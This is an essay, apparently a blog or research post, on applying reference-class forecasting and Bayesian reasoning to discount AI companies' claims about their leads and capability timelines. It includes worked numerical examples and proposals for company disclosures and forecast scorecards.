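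Some forecasts are too vague for an outsider to adjust. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027. "Could conceivably" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so there is no figure to discount. He also expects "transformative" capabilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.7. OpenAI can measure log-perplexity, but people could argue for years about which capabilities count as transformative.

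### Starting from similar cases

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that forecasts are overly optimistic because forecasters neglect the statistics of the past. *Reference-class forecasting* is a remedy that applies Kahneman and Tversky's external approach. The forecaster starts with the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class, and only then considers what is special about the new one.

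Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story about Daniel Kahneman's work on a school curriculum in Israel. Kahneman's team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

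Kahneman later wrote, in an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, that the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast was surely a fluke. Past cases give only a rough estimate, but that was enough to show that two years was far too short.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped the British government turn the idea into a routine. Officials look up how far similar projects went over budget and add a percentage to the new estimate. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh put its base cost at £255 million and added 25% for surprises and optimism, making about £319 million. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), report that, based on a comparison with 46 other rail projects, the tram line needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance.

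The method seems to work on average. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports an average overrun of 5% in 39 British transport projects approved after the government made the method mandatory in 2003, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 public projects. Of the 39 projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners used another method and aimed for 70%, only 53% did.

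The two British samples differ, since the earlier one wasn't limited to transport, and Park left out cancelled projects. A bigger budget also reduces overruns automatically, even if nobody has learned anything about the project. Individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method removed most of the average error, but officials couldn't use it to predict which projects would go wrong.

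*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on forecasting from the outcomes of similar past projects and found generally favorable but mixed results. One study found that the method beat its alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another found little reason to use it for Icelandic roads, where the existing forecasts were already good. In a simulation, combining past cases with a forecast for the specific project gave smaller errors than either alone. This is a reason to average a company's claim with the record of similar cases instead of ignoring the claim.

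### A 12-month claim

Suppose a company claims a 12-month lead, when past leads have averaged 2 months with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 2 months. Suppose also that similar claims have been 4 months too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months. These figures are invented because companies seldom state their leads in months and nobody has a proper record of the errors.

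Removing the usual bias leaves 12 − 4 = 8 months. The weight on this corrected claim depends on how much real leads vary compared with the errors in claims:

weight = 2² / (2² + 4²) = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2

The average past lead gets the remaining weight of 0.8:

estimate = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 months

The company's claim gets little weight because errors vary much more than actual leads do, so a very high claim is more likely to come from a big error than from a very long lead. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 months, so its 90% range runs from about a week to six months.

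The answer changes a lot if the company has a better record:

| Company's past claims | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | Corrected claim | Weight | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 months too high | 4 months | 8 months | 0.2 | 3.2 months |
| Right on average but erratic | None | 4 months | 12 months | 0.2 | 4.0 months |
| Too high by a steady amount | 4 months too high | 1 month | 8 months | 0.8 | 6.8 months |
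| Accurate | 1 month too high | 1 month | 11 months | 0.8 | 9.2 months |

Forecasts from a company that always exaggerates its lead by about four months are more useful to an outsider than forecasts that are right on average but erratic, because the outsider can subtract the four months. But it takes many claims to establish that a company is so consistent, since three accurate claims in a row could easily be luck.

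Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a similar calculation for construction. If similar rail projects cost $7 billion on average, a manager expects $4 billion, and the correlation between such forecasts and results is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. Using the correlation as the weight is right only if forecasts vary about as much as results do. In the example of the 12-month claim, claims vary more than twice as much as leads, so using the correlation of 0.45 as the weight would discount the claim too little, giving 4.7 months.

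The choice of past cases matters just as much. Companies' nine completed stays in first place on the ECI averaged 4.3 months, with a standard deviation of 3.7. If we use those figures instead of the invented ones, the weight rises to 0.46 and the estimate to 6.0 months, nearly twice the earlier estimate. These stays and the median model's seven weeks on top are both inexact measures of a lead, so an outsider should try both and distrust any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

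The formula also assumes that leads follow a bell curve, which makes a 12-month lead almost impossible. But GPT-4 led for about a year. Since very long leads do occasionally happen, the formula may discount too heavily when a company with a good record claims one.

Finally, suppose an independent laboratory tests both companies' unreleased models and measures a lead of one month, and the standard deviation of its errors is also one month. Combining this measurement with the estimate of 3.2 months gives a new estimate of 1.5 months, which is a larger change than the company's claim produced.

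### When does a claim carry information?

A company's claim is evidence only if the company would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has the best unreleased model. If its executives would say "we lead" 95% of the time whether or not it was true, the outsider's estimate should still be 30% after hearing them say it.

Now suppose they would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The chance rises to:

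(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

If these executives said nothing about leading, the chance would fall to about 6%, because they usually boast when they can.

A company's admission that it is behind can be stronger evidence than a claim that it leads. If a company would say it was behind 20% of the time when that was true, but only 1% of the time when it was ahead, an admission would lower the chance that it leads from 30% to 2%. Musk's statement that Grok was behind Anthropic's strongest model was therefore more informative than his claims to be first. The outsider needs to check that the admission goes against the speaker's interest, since a company lobbying for export controls may want its lead to look small.

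OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses was only partly against its interest. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision took some thought because it helped competitors, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for sharing the losses "at a real cost to itself". But the figures also showed rapid progress, which may have helped OpenAI raise the money it was seeking.

A bet can show what a founder believes. A founder who accepts an even-money bet that their company will be first presumably thinks the chance is above 50%, provided the stake is large enough to matter. A $10,000 bet would be weak evidence if the company were raising $10 billion, because the publicity could be worth more than the stake.

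Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe larger stakes in construction. Under British guidance, a local authority would pay at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance, and everything beyond it. They also recommend that private investors supply at least a third of a project's capital without a government guarantee. A founder could similarly agree to give investors some of the founder's own shares if a rival caught up within a year. But an overconfident founder would accept those terms too, so such commitments are better evidence that a company believes its forecast than that the forecast is right.

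Outside testing can show whether the company is right. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using non-public evidence, including a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR still depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, but it could disagree with the company publicly.

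Numbers that a company calculates for itself need more caution. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic used some internal benchmarks to produce its own version of the index. Anthropic estimated that its models' progress became 1.86 times as fast around the time of Claude Mythos Preview if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave both figures, but a company that published only the second could mislead people without saying anything false.

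### The case against discounting

Outsiders can make worse forecasts by thinking too much about companies' motives. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench because such scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one of the two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low.

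Companies have also forecast too cautiously. Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2026 was too low, so an outsider who cut it by 20% to correct for salesmanship would have made it less accurate.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, because a company that really is ahead has the same motive to say so. If a company's claim is worthless as evidence, it gets a weight of zero, and the estimate in the example returns to the average past lead of 2 months, not to zero. Concluding from a boast that the company must be behind would make sense only if companies boasted more when they were behind.

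People who suspect bias can be biased too. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who attribute cost overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism, and who note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. They also describe a study that found no optimism bias in a set of cost estimates and then blamed deliberate misrepresentation without clear evidence. Critics of AI companies can also blame misrepresentation without clear evidence. They may have readers who expect criticism, and a forecaster known for doubting AI would be embarrassed to admit that a company was right.

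Some of the best evidence exists only inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That argument is reasonable, though it suits Anthropic because it leaves outsiders relying on the company's own evidence. Outside tests can also become too easy. METR could say only that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

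Flyvbjerg acknowledges that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent. If AI starts to do most AI research and progress keeps accelerating, the short leads of 2023 to 2026 may be a poor guide to later ones. An outsider who relied only on those years would be slower than others to recognize a longer lead.

Discounting forecasts too heavily also causes mistakes. Cantarelli and colleagues report a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference-class forecasting would have stopped some worthwhile dams as well as some bad ones. Similarly, an official who dismissed every alarming claim from an AI company as marketing would avoid some false alarms but miss some real dangers.

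Companies may respond to a discount by inflating their forecasts, as founders can when they expect investors to mark them down. Project sponsors can submit lower cost estimates if they know that officials will raise them. Outsiders need to keep measuring forecast errors, because last year's correction may no longer be accurate.

### Different discounts for different forecasts

British transport officials use different corrections for different types of project. For an even chance of staying within budget, they added 15% to the estimated cost of a road and 40% to that of a railway. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* notes that the original 2004 study covered only costs, and extends the approach to schedules and benefits.

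Each kind of claim an AI company makes also needs its own discount. Claims about its lead over rivals need the largest discount because they depend on what those rivals are doing in secret. A record of launching products on time does little to support these claims, since a company can meet its own deadlines and still underestimate its rivals.

An outsider should mainly widen the range around a company's date for a new capability, rather than add a standard delay. Forecasts of driverless cars were years too early, but forecasts of mathematical research in 2026 were much too modest, and adding three years to every date would have made the mathematical forecasts worse. Flyvbjerg describes reference-class forecasting as moving the best guess towards the average of past cases and widening its range towards the range of those cases. If a company says 2028, an outsider might plan for anything from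 2027 to the mid-2030s. The range should be wider still if the forecast requires most of the economy to adopt the technology.

Product dates depend mostly on the company, so its own record is the best reference class. Suppose its last four launches took 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times as long as it had predicted. If it now promises a product in five months, multiplying by the median of 1.4 gives an estimate of seven. The correction should shrink as the launch approaches, because a company that has finished its tests knows far more about the launch date than an outsider can infer from its record.

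### What companies could publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have already made some useful disclosures. Both have published their pretraining losses, which Kaplan notes AI companies rarely share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can check these figures and report incidents. These disclosures and checks would make it harder for Anthropic to exaggerate its progress, though none of them measures a lead directly.

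Companies could also publish their release delays by stating, when they release a model, the date they first had it working internally. Rivals would learn little that would help them build a better model, since this one would already be on sale, but they could estimate their own leads more accurately.

Dated probabilities would help outsiders most, provided the company later scored them all. If a company gave ten independent forecasts an 80% chance each and only five came true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if each forecast really had an 80% chance, five or fewer would come true only about 3% of the time.

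The State of AI Report shows how to keep a record of forecasts, although its authors don't build frontier models. They never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they explain every verdict so that readers can dispute it. They published their scores even when only two of their ten predictions from 2025 fully came true.

No leading AI company appears to publish a full scorecard of this kind. Anthropic could start one with Jack Clark's forecast about an AI model fully training its successor, though it would first have to define "fully".
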